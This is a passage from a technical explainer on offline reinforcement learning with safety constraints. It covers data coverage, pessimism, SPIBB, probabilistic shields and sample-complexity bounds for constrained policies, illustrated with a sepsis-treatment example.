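A series of routine actions can lead to a state that the records barely cover, as with the repeated fluid doses in the first section. Suppose that every permitted action has a 5% chance of moving the patient into such a state. Over 18 four-hour blocks, the chance of this happening at least once is $1 - 0.95^{18}$, or about 60%. To keep that chance to 10%, the chance per block would have to be below 0.6%.

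*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes the same problem for whole trajectories. If the policy is never more than $C_{\mathcal{A}}$ times as likely as the clinicians to choose an action, a trajectory of $H$ steps can still be $(C_{\mathcal{A}})^H$ times as likely under the policy. Over 18 steps, that is 262,144 times for $C_{\mathcal{A}} = 2$ and 5.6 times for $C_{\mathcal{A}} = 1.1$.

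However, the data only have to cover the state–action pairs that the policy visits, not every trajectory that it might produce. Jiang and Xie give the example of a process with one state and two actions. Over 18 steps there are 262,144 possible sequences of actions, but a moderate number of records of each action is enough to evaluate all of them.

The *concentrability coefficient* measures this by the worst visit ratio:

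$$C_{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)}.$$

A pair that is not in the data counts as zero if the policy never visits it. If the policy does visit it, $C_\pi$ is infinite.

The toy patient from the first section, who is either in shock or stable, shows how much this number can vary. Suppose the records come from doctors who gave the drug to 98% of patients in shock and to no stable patients. Each row of the table gives each pair's share of visits.

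| Policy | Shock, give | Shock, withhold | Stable, give | Stable, withhold | $C_\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the records | 0.360 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.633 | 1 |
| Always give in shock only | 0.364 | 0 | 0 | 0.636 | 1.01 |
| Give to 80% in shock only | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.600 | 10.9 |
| Never give | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 90.8 |
| Always give in both states | above 0 | 0 | above 0 | 0 | infinite |

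*Uniform coverage* requires a finite $C_\pi$ for every policy under consideration. These records do not meet this requirement because they contain no stable patient on the drug. *Single-policy coverage* requires a finite $C_\pi$ only for the policy that the learner is meant to match. If that policy gives the drug to every patient in shock and to nobody else, the records cover it almost perfectly.

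A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value needs uniform coverage, because overestimating any one policy can lead it to pick that policy. *Pessimism* removes this requirement by ranking policies by the lowest value consistent with the data. Suppose the estimated value is 30 ± 2 for a policy the data cover well and 45 ± 25 for one they cover poorly. The second policy has the higher estimate, but its lower bound is 20 and the first policy's is 28, so a pessimistic learner picks the first.

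If the bounds are valid, the chosen policy's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as any rival's lower bound. The chosen policy can therefore fall short of a rival by at most the gap between the rival's true value and its lower bound. In Jiang and Xie's theorems, the possible shortfall grows with $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $C$ is the rival's own coefficient with pessimism, or the largest coefficient of any policy without it. With pessimism, matching a rival with a coefficient of 90.8 therefore takes about 90 times as many records as matching one with a coefficient of 1.01.

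The learner can't calculate $C_\pi$ exactly, because the states and actions a policy visits depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Pessimistic methods avoid the calculation by keeping every value function that fits the data reasonably well and scoring each policy by the least favourable of them.

The maximum ratio can also overstate how poorly the data cover a policy. Jiang and Xie mention an alternative that averages the squared ratio over the data and never exceeds $C_\pi$. For the policy that treats 80% of patients in shock, this average is 1.7, while $C_\pi$ is 10.9, because the poorly covered pair makes up only 8% of the policy's visits.

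### What partial coverage cannot guarantee

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that a learner can fail even if the data cover the best policy and two further conditions hold. The first is that the learner's list of candidate value functions includes the correct one. The second, *Bellman completeness*, is that updating any candidate by one step of the learning rule gives another function on the list.

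The counterexample starts with a choice between two actions, whose average immediate rewards are 1/2 and $1/2 + \Delta$. The better action eventually leads to a state where the recorded action has a high reward. The other leads to a state where one of two unrecorded actions has an equally high reward, but the learner can't tell from the data which one. The learner therefore has to identify the better first action. Its records are separate steps, not whole trajectories, and with enough intermediate states it can't work out where each first action leads. It has to detect the difference $\Delta$ from the immediate rewards, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records. If $\Delta$ is 0.01, it needs about 10,000 records, even though the list has only four candidates and $C_\pi$ for the best policy is at most 2. Whole trajectories help only if they are short.

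Liu, Snyder and Wei split the difficulty into estimating values and choosing a policy that does well despite the remaining uncertainty. For each part they identify three conditions that make it manageable, which gives nine combinations, seven of them new. Under one condition, the learner is penalized for departing from a reference policy, which works much like the divergence constraint. The number of records needed then grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many records. Under the best earlier result, which had the inverse fourth power, it took 16 times as many. The guarantee is for reward minus the penalty, so staying close to a poor reference policy is still a drawback.

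### Doing no worse than a baseline

Hospitals already have a policy, namely what their clinicians do. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argues that decision-makers would be hard to convince to switch if the new policy might perform considerably worse. *Safe policy improvement* turns this concern into a constraint:

$$\Pr\big[\, V_r^{\pi}(\rho) \ge V_r^{\pi_\beta}(\rho) - \zeta \,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

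With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value is at most $\zeta$ below the baseline's. "Safe" here refers to reward, so a policy could satisfy the constraint while causing more low-oxygen blocks if the reward doesn't count them.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, introduced a widely used method called SPIBB. It chooses a threshold $N_\wedge$ and copies the baseline's probability for every state–action pair with fewer records than that. It then moves the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value. Their worked example has four actions, which could be four doses:

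| Dose | Estimated value | Baseline | Enough records? | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | No | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | No | 20% | 20% |

An unconstrained learner would give everyone dose 4. SPIBB keeps dose 4 at 20% because its high estimate comes from too few records. It also keeps dose 1 at 10%, although that dose looks worst, because dose 1 has too few records as well. The relaxed version of SPIBB may use doses with too few records less often, but not more often.

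For SPIBB, but not the relaxed version, Laroche and colleagues prove that the constraint holds with

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|2^{|\mathcal{S}|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \Big(\widehat{V}_r^{\pi}(\rho) - \widehat{V}_r^{\pi_\beta}(\rho)\Big).$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\widehat{V}$ is a value in the model fitted to the records. The first term allows for errors in the model, and the bracket subtracts the estimated improvement. The proof treats each poorly recorded stretch of a trajectory as time spent under the baseline, so the learner's own choices involve only state-action pairs with enough records.

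For sepsis, the formula requires far more data than Gottesman and colleagues had. With 750 states, 25 actions, $V_{\max} = 100$, $\gamma = 0.95$, 95% confidence and an allowed loss of 10 points (roughly five percentage points of survival), it requires about 680 million records of each state-action pair that the learner may change, before subtracting any estimated improvement. Their whole cohort has about 250,000 four-hour blocks.

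Most of this requirement comes from the term $2^{|\mathcal{S}|}$, which allows for every state to follow every other. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) remove this term by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions, first whether the patient moves to state 1, then, if not, whether the patient moves to state 2, and so on. The number of records required then grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of the number itself. In the sepsis example, this cuts the requirement more than twentyfold but still requires around 30 million records. Simão reduces the data needed by orders of magnitude in problems where each variable depends on only a few others, if the learner can exploit that structure.

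In practice researchers pick a small $N_\wedge$ and test the resulting policy. Laroche and colleagues ran an experiment 100,000 times on a 5-by-5 grid where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. An ordinary learner improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on estimates for state-action pairs it had seen only once or twice. The relaxed version of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, and the strict version did slightly worse. The theorem guarantees neither result, because with $N_\wedge = 20$ the first term of $\zeta$ is over 100 on a task whose scores lie between 0 and 1. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) likewise found that the guarantees help only with huge amounts of data.

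SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities, but when the baseline is the clinicians' policy, nobody has written them down. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimate the baseline from the records and prove that a guarantee relative to the true baseline still holds. Using the estimate reduced performance only slightly in their experiments.

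### A shield built from records

Safe policy improvement falls back on the baseline when records are scarce, so it relies on the baseline being safe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption by adding a *shield*, a rule that removes actions that can't be shown to be safe. They assume the designer knows the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions, leaving only the transition probabilities unknown.

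The method first puts an interval around each estimated transition probability. With $N$ records of a state–action pair, the interval extends on each side by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance of error, $\delta_{\mathbb{I}}$, divided by the number of possible transitions. One of their test problems has 50 states, four actions and four possible outcomes for each pair, or 800 transitions. With $\delta_{\mathbb{I}} = 0.1$, the margin is 22 percentage points for 100 records and 7 points for 1,000.

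The method then works out, for each action, the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. It assumes the least favourable probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible choices afterwards:

$$\mathbb{Q}(s,a) = \min_{T \in \text{intervals}} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\mathbb{V}(s'), \qquad \mathbb{V}(s) = \max_a \mathbb{Q}(s,a),$$

with $\mathbb{V} = 1$ in target states and $\mathbb{V} = 0$ in unsafe ones. The shield permits an action only if $\mathbb{Q}(s,a) > 1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is the highest acceptable risk. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state in 5% of its records and otherwise reaches a target. With $\theta = 0.2$ and the margins above, the shield blocks the action after 100 records, when the risk could be 27%, and permits it after 1,000, when it could be 12%.

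The theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta_{\mathbb{I}}$, the true probability of reaching a target safely after a permitted action is at least $1-\theta$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, and the union bound together imply that all the intervals contain the true probabilities with probability at least $1-\delta_{\mathbb{I}}$. When they do, the lowest probability of safely reaching the target that the intervals allow is no higher than the true one.

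The guarantee covers each action on the assumption that the safest choices follow it, so it doesn't limit the total risk of a policy that keeps taking permitted risks. Suppose a patient can leave intensive care safely at any time, while an alternative treatment carries a 15% chance of an unsafe state and otherwise leaves the patient's state unchanged. With $\theta = 0.2$, the shield can permit the alternative because the patient could leave safely afterwards. But a policy that chose it for 18 blocks in a row would put 95% of patients in the unsafe state. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this type of shield ignores risk already taken.

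The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one permitted action. When a state has none, the method allows the least risky action and any others close to it, but the guarantee no longer holds. This would often happen with the sickest patients.

Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with SPIBB. They remove blocked actions from the baseline and divide their probability equally among the permitted actions. The new policy's guarantee of improvement is relative to this modified baseline, not to what the clinicians did, so if the shield wrongly blocks a good treatment, the new policy could be worse than current practice.

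They tested the combination on four simulated tasks with 26 to about 118,000 states, running each experiment 1,000 times. With small datasets, the shielded methods generally did better both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. With large datasets, the difference mostly disappeared. On the largest task, a simplified Pacman game, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. The main evidence of safety is indirect. Unsafe states carry negative rewards in these tasks, and the shielded policies' average rewards mostly stayed above zero. But a policy can have a positive average reward and still visit unsafe states.

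### Harmful habits and missing treatments

The vasopressor table shows both drawbacks of staying near the data. Every constraint in the table allows the low dose for all patients, even if that dose is harmful, and forbids the very high dose, even if it would be safer. A no-worse-than-baseline constraint has a similar weakness, because it would allow a policy with the same death rate as the clinicians.

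A shield can remove a common treatment, but only if the designer has listed the resulting harm as an unsafe state. It can't establish the safety of a treatment that nobody has recorded, and it may also block a good treatment with few records. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action's risk could be anywhere from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, so a cautious shield blocks it. Their learner can collect more data to narrow the interval, but an offline learner can't, so the action stays blocked even if its true risk is 10%. The guardian set that Yan and colleagues learn from sepsis records also depends on which treatments clinicians tried.

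## How is an expected-cost limit proved to hold with finite data?

A learner with fixed data can only estimate a policy's cost, so a policy whose estimated cost is just under the limit may actually exceed it. *Constraint tightening* sets a stricter limit during learning, which leaves a margin for estimation error. Chen and colleagues prove that this works when there are finitely many states and actions, even if the records cover only some treatments. Given enough recorded transitions, their algorithm returns a policy that, with high probability, fully meets every cost limit and earns almost as much reward as the best policy that does so.

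### Writing the problem as a linear programme

The proof replaces the unknown policy with its occupancy measure $\nu$, the discounted number of visits to each state–action pair. With $I$ cost limits, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a} \nu(s',a) = \rho(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(s,a) \;\text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, c_i(s,a) \le \kappa_i \;\text{ for every } i.$$

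The equation requires visits to match arrivals, as in the first section's toy example of a patient who is either in shock or stable. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy it are the occupancy measure of some policy, so the learner can search over $\nu$ instead of over policies without losing anything. This also makes the problem simpler, because reward and cost are weighted sums of the visits. They are not weighted sums of the policy's action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late state depends on the product of those probabilities along the way.

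Suppose the designer wants to limit the toy patient's exposure to the drug, so each block on it costs 1 and the limit is 1.6 discounted blocks. Each stable block still earns a reward of 1, and the drug does nothing for stable patients. Let $g$ be the visits to "shock, give", $w$ the visits to "shock, withhold" and $y$ the visits to "stable, withhold". The balance rule reduces to $y = 1.75g + 0.5w$ and $g + w + y = 5$, which leaves one free choice, and the reward is

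$$y = 1.67 + 0.83\,g.$$

Each extra discounted block on the drug adds 0.83 stable blocks. The best policy therefore uses the whole allowance, with $g = 1.6$, $w = 0.4$ and $y = 3$. This is the policy from the first section, which gives the drug to 80% of patients in shock.

### Why the best policy needs few state–action pairs

If a linear programme has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible set, and at a corner the number of non-zero unknowns is no larger than the number of conditions. Here there is one condition for each state and one for each cost limit. Some optimal policy therefore visits at most

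$$\mathcal{N} = \min\{|\mathcal{S}| + I,\; |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\}$$

state–action pairs. In the toy example that is 2 + 1 = 3, which is exactly how many the best policy uses.

With 750 states, 25 doses and two cost limits, $\mathcal{N}$ is 752 out of 18,750 possible state-dose pairs. A policy that visits all 750 states needs at least one pair for each, which leaves two. It can therefore randomise in at most two states and must choose a single dose in every other state. So although an average-cost limit can force a policy to treat similar patients differently at random, as noted earlier, it need not do so often.

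The learner doesn't know in advance which 752 pairs matter, but it needs less data because only 752 do.

### Restricting the programme to what the data cover

Chen and colleagues add two caps to the programme. Let $d^{\nu}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\nu(s,a)$ be each pair's share of the policy's visits and $d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$ its share of the data. The permitted occupancies are those with

$$\frac{d^{\nu}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)} \le \psi \;\text{ for every } (s,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{s,a} \frac{d^{\nu}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)} \le \mathcal{N}\psi.$$

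The cap on each pair is the visit-ratio constraint from the previous section. The cap on the sum follows from the corner argument, because a policy that uses only $\mathcal{N}$ pairs, each with a ratio of at most $\psi$, can't exceed it. With $\psi = 10$ the sum is at most 7,520, but without this cap it could reach 187,500. The noise in the learning algorithm grows with the sum, so the tighter cap reduces the data needed by a factor of about 25. The coverage coefficient $C^*$ is the smallest $\psi$ for which these caps still allow an optimal policy.

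The caps can conflict with the cost limit. In the previous section's toy records, "shock, withhold" makes up only 0.7% of the data. With $\psi = 5$, the caps let a policy withhold the drug only rarely, so every permitted policy uses at least 1.72 discounted blocks of it and exceeds the limit of 1.6. The best policy is permitted only once $\psi$ reaches 10.9.

### Putting a price on each rule

The balance rule contains the unknown probabilities $P$, so the learner can't check it directly. Chen and colleagues move the balance rule and the cost limits into the objective and attach a *multiplier* to each, which acts as a price for breaking it. The multiplier $V(s)$ is the price of a mismatch in the visits to state $s$, and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ is the price of each unit of cost above limit $i$. The result is called the *Lagrangian*:

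$$\mathcal{L}(V,\lambda,\nu) = \sum_{s}\rho(s)V(s) + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\nu(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)}\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - V(s) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i(s,a)\Big)\right].$$

Here $u_i(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\kappa_i - c_i(s,a)$ is how far a step's cost is below a per-step share of the limit. The learner looks for a *saddle point*, which maximises $\mathcal{L}$ over the permitted $\nu$ and minimises it over $V$ and $\lambda$. The minimisation enforces the constraints, because whenever $\nu$ violates one, adjusting that constraint's multiplier lowers $\mathcal{L}$.

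The transition probabilities no longer appear in this formula. Each recorded step supplies its own next state $s'$, so an average over the records estimates the expression. The weight $\nu/d^{\mathcal{D}}$ corrects for the difference between how often the new policy would visit a pair and how often the clinicians did. The caps limit how much weight any single record gets.

The algorithm uses part of the dataset to estimate $d^{\mathcal{D}}$, with a small floor for rare pairs. It then processes the remaining records one at a time. For each record, it raises $\lambda_i$ if the cost was above the per-step share, adjusts the multipliers of the states involved, and shifts $\nu$ towards the recorded pair if the expression in the large brackets is positive or away from it if negative. It then rescales $\nu$ to fit the caps. At the end, it averages all the versions of $\nu$ and computes the policy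 from that average.

The toy example shows why averaging helps. The correct penalty for drug use is 0.83 per block. With a lower penalty, the highest-scoring policy gives the drug to everyone in shock and breaks the limit, and with a higher one it never gives the drug. At exactly 0.83, every mixture of these two policies scores the same, so the score can't identify the right one. An algorithm that keeps adjusting the penalty can switch back and forth between the two policies, but the average of its answers settles at 88% of one and 12% of the other, which uses 1.6 blocks.

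Searching over occupancies also avoids a problem with methods that adjust a policy directly. Such methods must estimate the cost of every trial policy to know whether to raise the penalty on cost. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, point out that the data may cover the best policy well but not these intermediate ones. The penalty updates then become unreliable.

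### Room to spare: Slater's condition

*Slater's condition* is the assumption that some policy $\tilde\pi$ satisfies every limit with room to spare:

$$V_{c_i}^{\tilde\pi}(\rho) \le \kappa_i - \frac{\varphi}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every } i, \text{ with } \varphi > 0.$$

The number $\varphi$ measures the room per step, and dividing it by $1-\gamma$ gives the discounted total. A single policy must have room under all the limits at once. It isn't enough for one policy to have ample room under the oxygen limit but barely meet the urine limit while another does the reverse. In the toy example, never giving the drug uses none of the 1.6-block allowance, so the total room is 1.6 and $\varphi = 0.32$.

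Slater's condition keeps the prices from growing without limit. At the saddle point no policy can score more than the best reward, and the roomy policy scores its own reward plus its room multiplied by the prices. Therefore

$$V_r^{\tilde\pi}(\rho) + \frac{\varphi}{1-\gamma}\sum_i \lambda_i^* \;\le\; V_r^{*}(\rho), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i \lambda_i^* \le \frac{2}{\varphi}.$$

The last step holds because rewards lie between −1 and 1, so two policies' values can differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. In the toy example, the bound is 6.25 and the actual loss in value is 0.83.

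The condition also limits how much reward the learner loses by tightening. Suppose the learner replaces each limit $\kappa_i$ with $\kappa_i - \xi$. Mixing the best policy's occupancy with a share $(1-\gamma)\xi/\varphi$ of the roomy policy's occupancy frees exactly $\xi$ of room. The mixture's reward falls by at most that share times $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is

$$\frac{2\xi}{\varphi}.$$

The best policy under the tighter limit does at least as well as this mixture. If the toy designer tightens the limit from 1.6 blocks to 1.5, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.63 on the loss, but the actual loss is 0.08.

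The last step is to choose a margin large enough to absorb the error. Chen and colleagues choose an accuracy level $\epsilon$ and set the margin to $\xi = 5\varphi\epsilon$. They also let the Lagrange multipliers rise to $8/\varphi$, four times the largest possible optimal value, so that the penalty for breaking a limit always outweighs the reward gained. With enough records, the bounds in their proof add up to a reward loss of at most about $11\epsilon$, of which $10\epsilon$ comes from tightening. The policy can exceed the tightened limits by at most about $2.75\varphi\epsilon$, which is less than the margin, so it still meets the real limits.

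The theorem also requires the roomy policy to lie within the data caps. In the toy records, a cap of $\psi = 10.9$ allows the best policy but none that uses less of the drug, so the room is zero. A cap of $\psi = 20$ allows policies that use as little as 1.42 blocks, which gives $\varphi = 0.036$ instead of 0.32. Never giving the drug would provide plenty of room, but that policy falls outside these caps because the doctors almost never withheld the drug.

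### When the coverage is unknown

The user must choose $\psi$ before running the algorithm, but $C^*$ depends on the best policy, which is unknown. If $\psi$ is too small, the caps exclude the best policy, and the theorem allows both some violation of the limits and a loss of reward.

Chen and colleagues solve this by starting with a small $\psi$ and doubling it. After each run they use fresh records to check that the resulting $\nu$ roughly obeys the balance rule and that its estimated costs are low enough. A failed check shows, with high probability, that $\psi$ is below $C^*$. The procedure stops when two consecutive runs pass with little improvement in reward between them. If $C^* = 10$, it might try 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, using about twice as many records in total as the last run alone. It can stop too early if one doubling brings little improvement, and the policy is then still safe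 but its reward may be further from the best.

### Why zero violation is impossible without room to spare

Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call Slater's condition mild because a designer can create some room by slightly loosening any achievable limits. But a slight loosening gives only a small $\varphi$, and the data requirement grows with $1/\varphi^2$. Suppose the limit is one discounted low-oxygen block per patient and the lowest average any policy can achieve is 0.95. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the room of 0.05 gives $\varphi = 0.005$, so $1/\varphi^2$ is 40,000. If the lowest achievable average is 0.5, $1/\varphi^2$ is 400.

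Chen and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can guarantee zero violation when even the safest policy only just meets the limit. Their counterexample has one limit and no reward, so the algorithm only has to be safe. The patient repeatedly arrives in one of $|\mathcal{S}|$ states (a simplified count) and receives one of two treatments. One treatment leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The other leads to the bad state slightly more often, by an amount that depends on a small number $\varpi$. The better treatment varies from state to state in an unknown pattern. The limit requires the patient to spend at least as much discounted time in the good state as in the bad one.

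Only one policy meets this limit, which is to choose the better treatment in every state, and it does so with nothing to spare. Choosing wrongly in even one state breaks the limit, and good luck elsewhere can't make up for it because no treatment is better than even. The data cover both treatments, but if $\varpi$ is small enough, $n$ records can't reveal the pattern. For every algorithm there is then a pattern for which the expected violation is at least of the order of

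$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\; \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,C}{(1-\gamma)^3\, n}}\right\}.$$

Four times as many records halve this violation, but no finite number brings it to zero.

Tightening the limit wouldn't help, because no policy meets the tighter version. The argument uses Fano's inequality, which implies that a learner can't reliably pick the right answer from a large set of possibilities when the data look almost the same under all of them. Here the set contains at least $e^{|\mathcal{S}|/8}$ patterns, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of the states.

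### How many records the guarantee needs

Chen and colleagues' algorithm achieves the guarantee with a number of transitions of the order of

$$\frac{\mathcal{N}\, C^*}{\varphi^2 (1-\gamma)^4 \epsilon^2},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove a lower bound, which applies to every possible algorithm:

$$\frac{\mathcal{N}\, C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3 \epsilon^2}.$$

If the dataset has fewer transitions than the lower bound, there is a process on which the algorithm either loses more than $\epsilon$ in expected reward or substantially exceeds the limits.

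In the cases used to prove the lower bound, the learner must decide in each of many states whether an action is slightly better or slightly worse than a neutral alternative. The cost limits force the best policy to spread its choices over several actions in the same state, so extra limits add more of these decisions, and $\mathcal{N}$ grows with the number of limits until it reaches the total number of state-action pairs. The coverage coefficient $C^*$ enters the bound because, if a pair appears in the data $C^*$ times less often than the policy visits it, the learner needs $C^*$ times as many records in total.

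The factor $1/\epsilon^2$ arises because estimating an average to within $\epsilon$ usually takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. The horizon factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ has two sources. After each decision the patient stays in a good or bad state for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so a difference of $\varpi$ in the probabilities of these states changes the total reward by about $\varpi/(1-\gamma)$. To keep the reward error at $\epsilon$, the learner must detect a difference of $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ in the probabilities, which takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ records of the decision. Only about a $1-\gamma$ share of all records are of decisions that matter, so the total number of records needed is larger by another factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)$.

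For sepsis, take 750 states, 25 actions, two limits, a coverage coefficient of 10, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 1$. Total discounted rewards lie between −10 and 10, so an error of 1 is 5% of the range. The lower bound is

$$\frac{752 \times 10}{0.1^3 \times 1^2} \approx 7.5 \text{ million transitions.}$$

Chen and colleagues state their theorem for at least eight limits, but an earlier bound for problems with no limits, which has $|\mathcal{S}|$ in place of $\mathcal{N}$, also gives 7.5 million transitions. About 19,000 intensive-care stays provide roughly 340,000 transitions if every stay lasts the full 18 blocks, so the bound is about 22 times that number. The next table varies one number at a time.

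| Example | Lower bound, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| As above | 7.5 million |
| 100 states instead of 750 | 1 million |
| Coverage coefficient of 2 instead of 10 | 1.5 million |
| Coverage coefficient of 100 | 75 million |
| Permitted error of 0.5 | 30 million |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 60 million |

The guarantee depends little on the number of doses, because the best policy uses only a few of them in each state, but it depends heavily on coverage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a process described by five numbers per state–action pair, for which a coverage coefficient of 10,000 would still make the guarantee useless.

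The lower bound is a worst-case result. It shows that no method can guarantee a good and safe policy for every process of this size from only 340,000 transitions. That many transitions may still be enough to learn a good sepsis policy, because real patients may be easier to learn about than the hardest process of the same size.

The upper bound is much larger. Its extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ raises 7.5 million to 75 million, and $\varphi = 0.05$ then raises it to 30 billion. Ignoring constants also makes the result look better than it is. The proof's first step, estimating how often each pair occurs in the data, requires

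$$\frac{512\,\mathcal{N}\psi}{\varphi^2(1-\gamma)^4(\epsilon/100)^2}\,\ln\frac{6|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

records. With $\psi = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is more than five quadrillion even at $\varphi = 1$, the largest possible value. The algorithm may work well with far fewer, but this theorem can't show it.

These figures also assume that each transition is an independent draw. Transitions from the same patient are not independent, because one block's final state is the next block's starting state. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to a single long trajectory, but this multiplies the data requirement by the square of the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on the current one. A mixing time of 5 means 25 times as many records. Hospital data fit neither version exactly, because they consist of many short trajectories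 that end in discharge or death.

### What other work adds to these bounds

Chen and colleagues call their algorithm optimal up to a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but their comparison treats $\varphi$ as a constant. Work with simulators shows that the dependence on $\varphi$ is real. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the learner can request samples of what follows any state–action pair, and they compare two goals. If the policy may break the limit by up to $\epsilon$, the learner needs about

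$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$$

samples, the same as with no limit at all. If the policy must not break the limit, it needs $1/\varphi^2$ times as many, and they prove that this is unavoidable. With 750 states, 25 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 1$, about 19 million samples are enough when small violations are allowed. With $\varphi = 0.1$, zero violation takes about 1.9 billion.

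A small mistake about cost can cause a large loss of reward. If the learner overestimates the best policy's cost by $\varphi\epsilon$, it may reject that policy and choose one that earns about $\epsilon$ less. It must therefore estimate the cost $1/\varphi$ times more precisely than the reward, which takes $1/\varphi^2$ times as many samples. Offline learners can't avoid this factor in general either, because an offline dataset may have equal numbers of records for every state-action pair.

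When small violations are allowed, Vaswani and colleagues loosen the limit slightly during learning so that estimation error doesn't exclude the best policy, and they tighten it when violations are forbidden. The choice between "at most one bad block on average" and "at most about one" can change the data requirement a hundredfold.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) studies long-run average reward, without discounting, and proves that the samples needed for zero violation again grow with the inverse square of the room to spare, $\varphi$. When there are several limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) takes each policy's smallest margin and defines the room as the largest of these. The true value of $\varphi$ is hard to estimate in practice, but any positive underestimate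 will work, though it requires more samples. Vaswani and colleagues can estimate $\varphi$ to within a factor of two by requesting more samples, whereas Chen and colleagues' offline method takes it as known.

The extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is probably avoidable. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) removes it with a pessimistic method, reaching $|\mathcal{S}|C^*/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$, but only for offline problems without cost limits. Cost limits introduce $\varphi$.

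Other offline work relaxes the assumptions instead of improving the rate. Hong and colleagues also satisfy the constraint exactly by learning under a stricter threshold. Their data requirement grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, and they assume that the data cover every candidate policy. Ko and colleagues need coverage of only one optimal policy and extend the method to large state spaces. They keep the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate, but their guarantee allows a small violation.

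Ko and colleagues also identify a weakness in a common way of turning an occupancy measure into a policy, which is to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high ratio $\nu/d^{\mathcal{D}}$. They construct a process with two states and two actions in which the ratios are correct and copying would work with unlimited data. With a finite sample, copying still returns a worse policy with a probability that does not shrink as the sample grows. Their method avoids this by optimising the policy directly.

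### What "with high probability" covers

The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of the dataset. If 100 hospitals each collected records from the same process and ran the same algorithm with $\delta = 0.05$, on average at least 95 of them would get a policy that meets the limits and earns nearly the best reward. A hospital can't tell from the theorem whether its own policy is one of these.

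Greater confidence requires little extra data, because $\delta$ enters the main bound only through the logarithm of $\psi|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|I/\delta$. In the sepsis example, reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% raises that logarithm from 15.8 to 19.7, which increases the data requirement by about a quarter.

Even with a lucky dataset, the theorem limits only the average cost over all patients the policy treats. A few patients can still spend their whole stay in danger, as under policy B in the second section, so a 95% confidence level doesn't mean that 95% of patients are safe.

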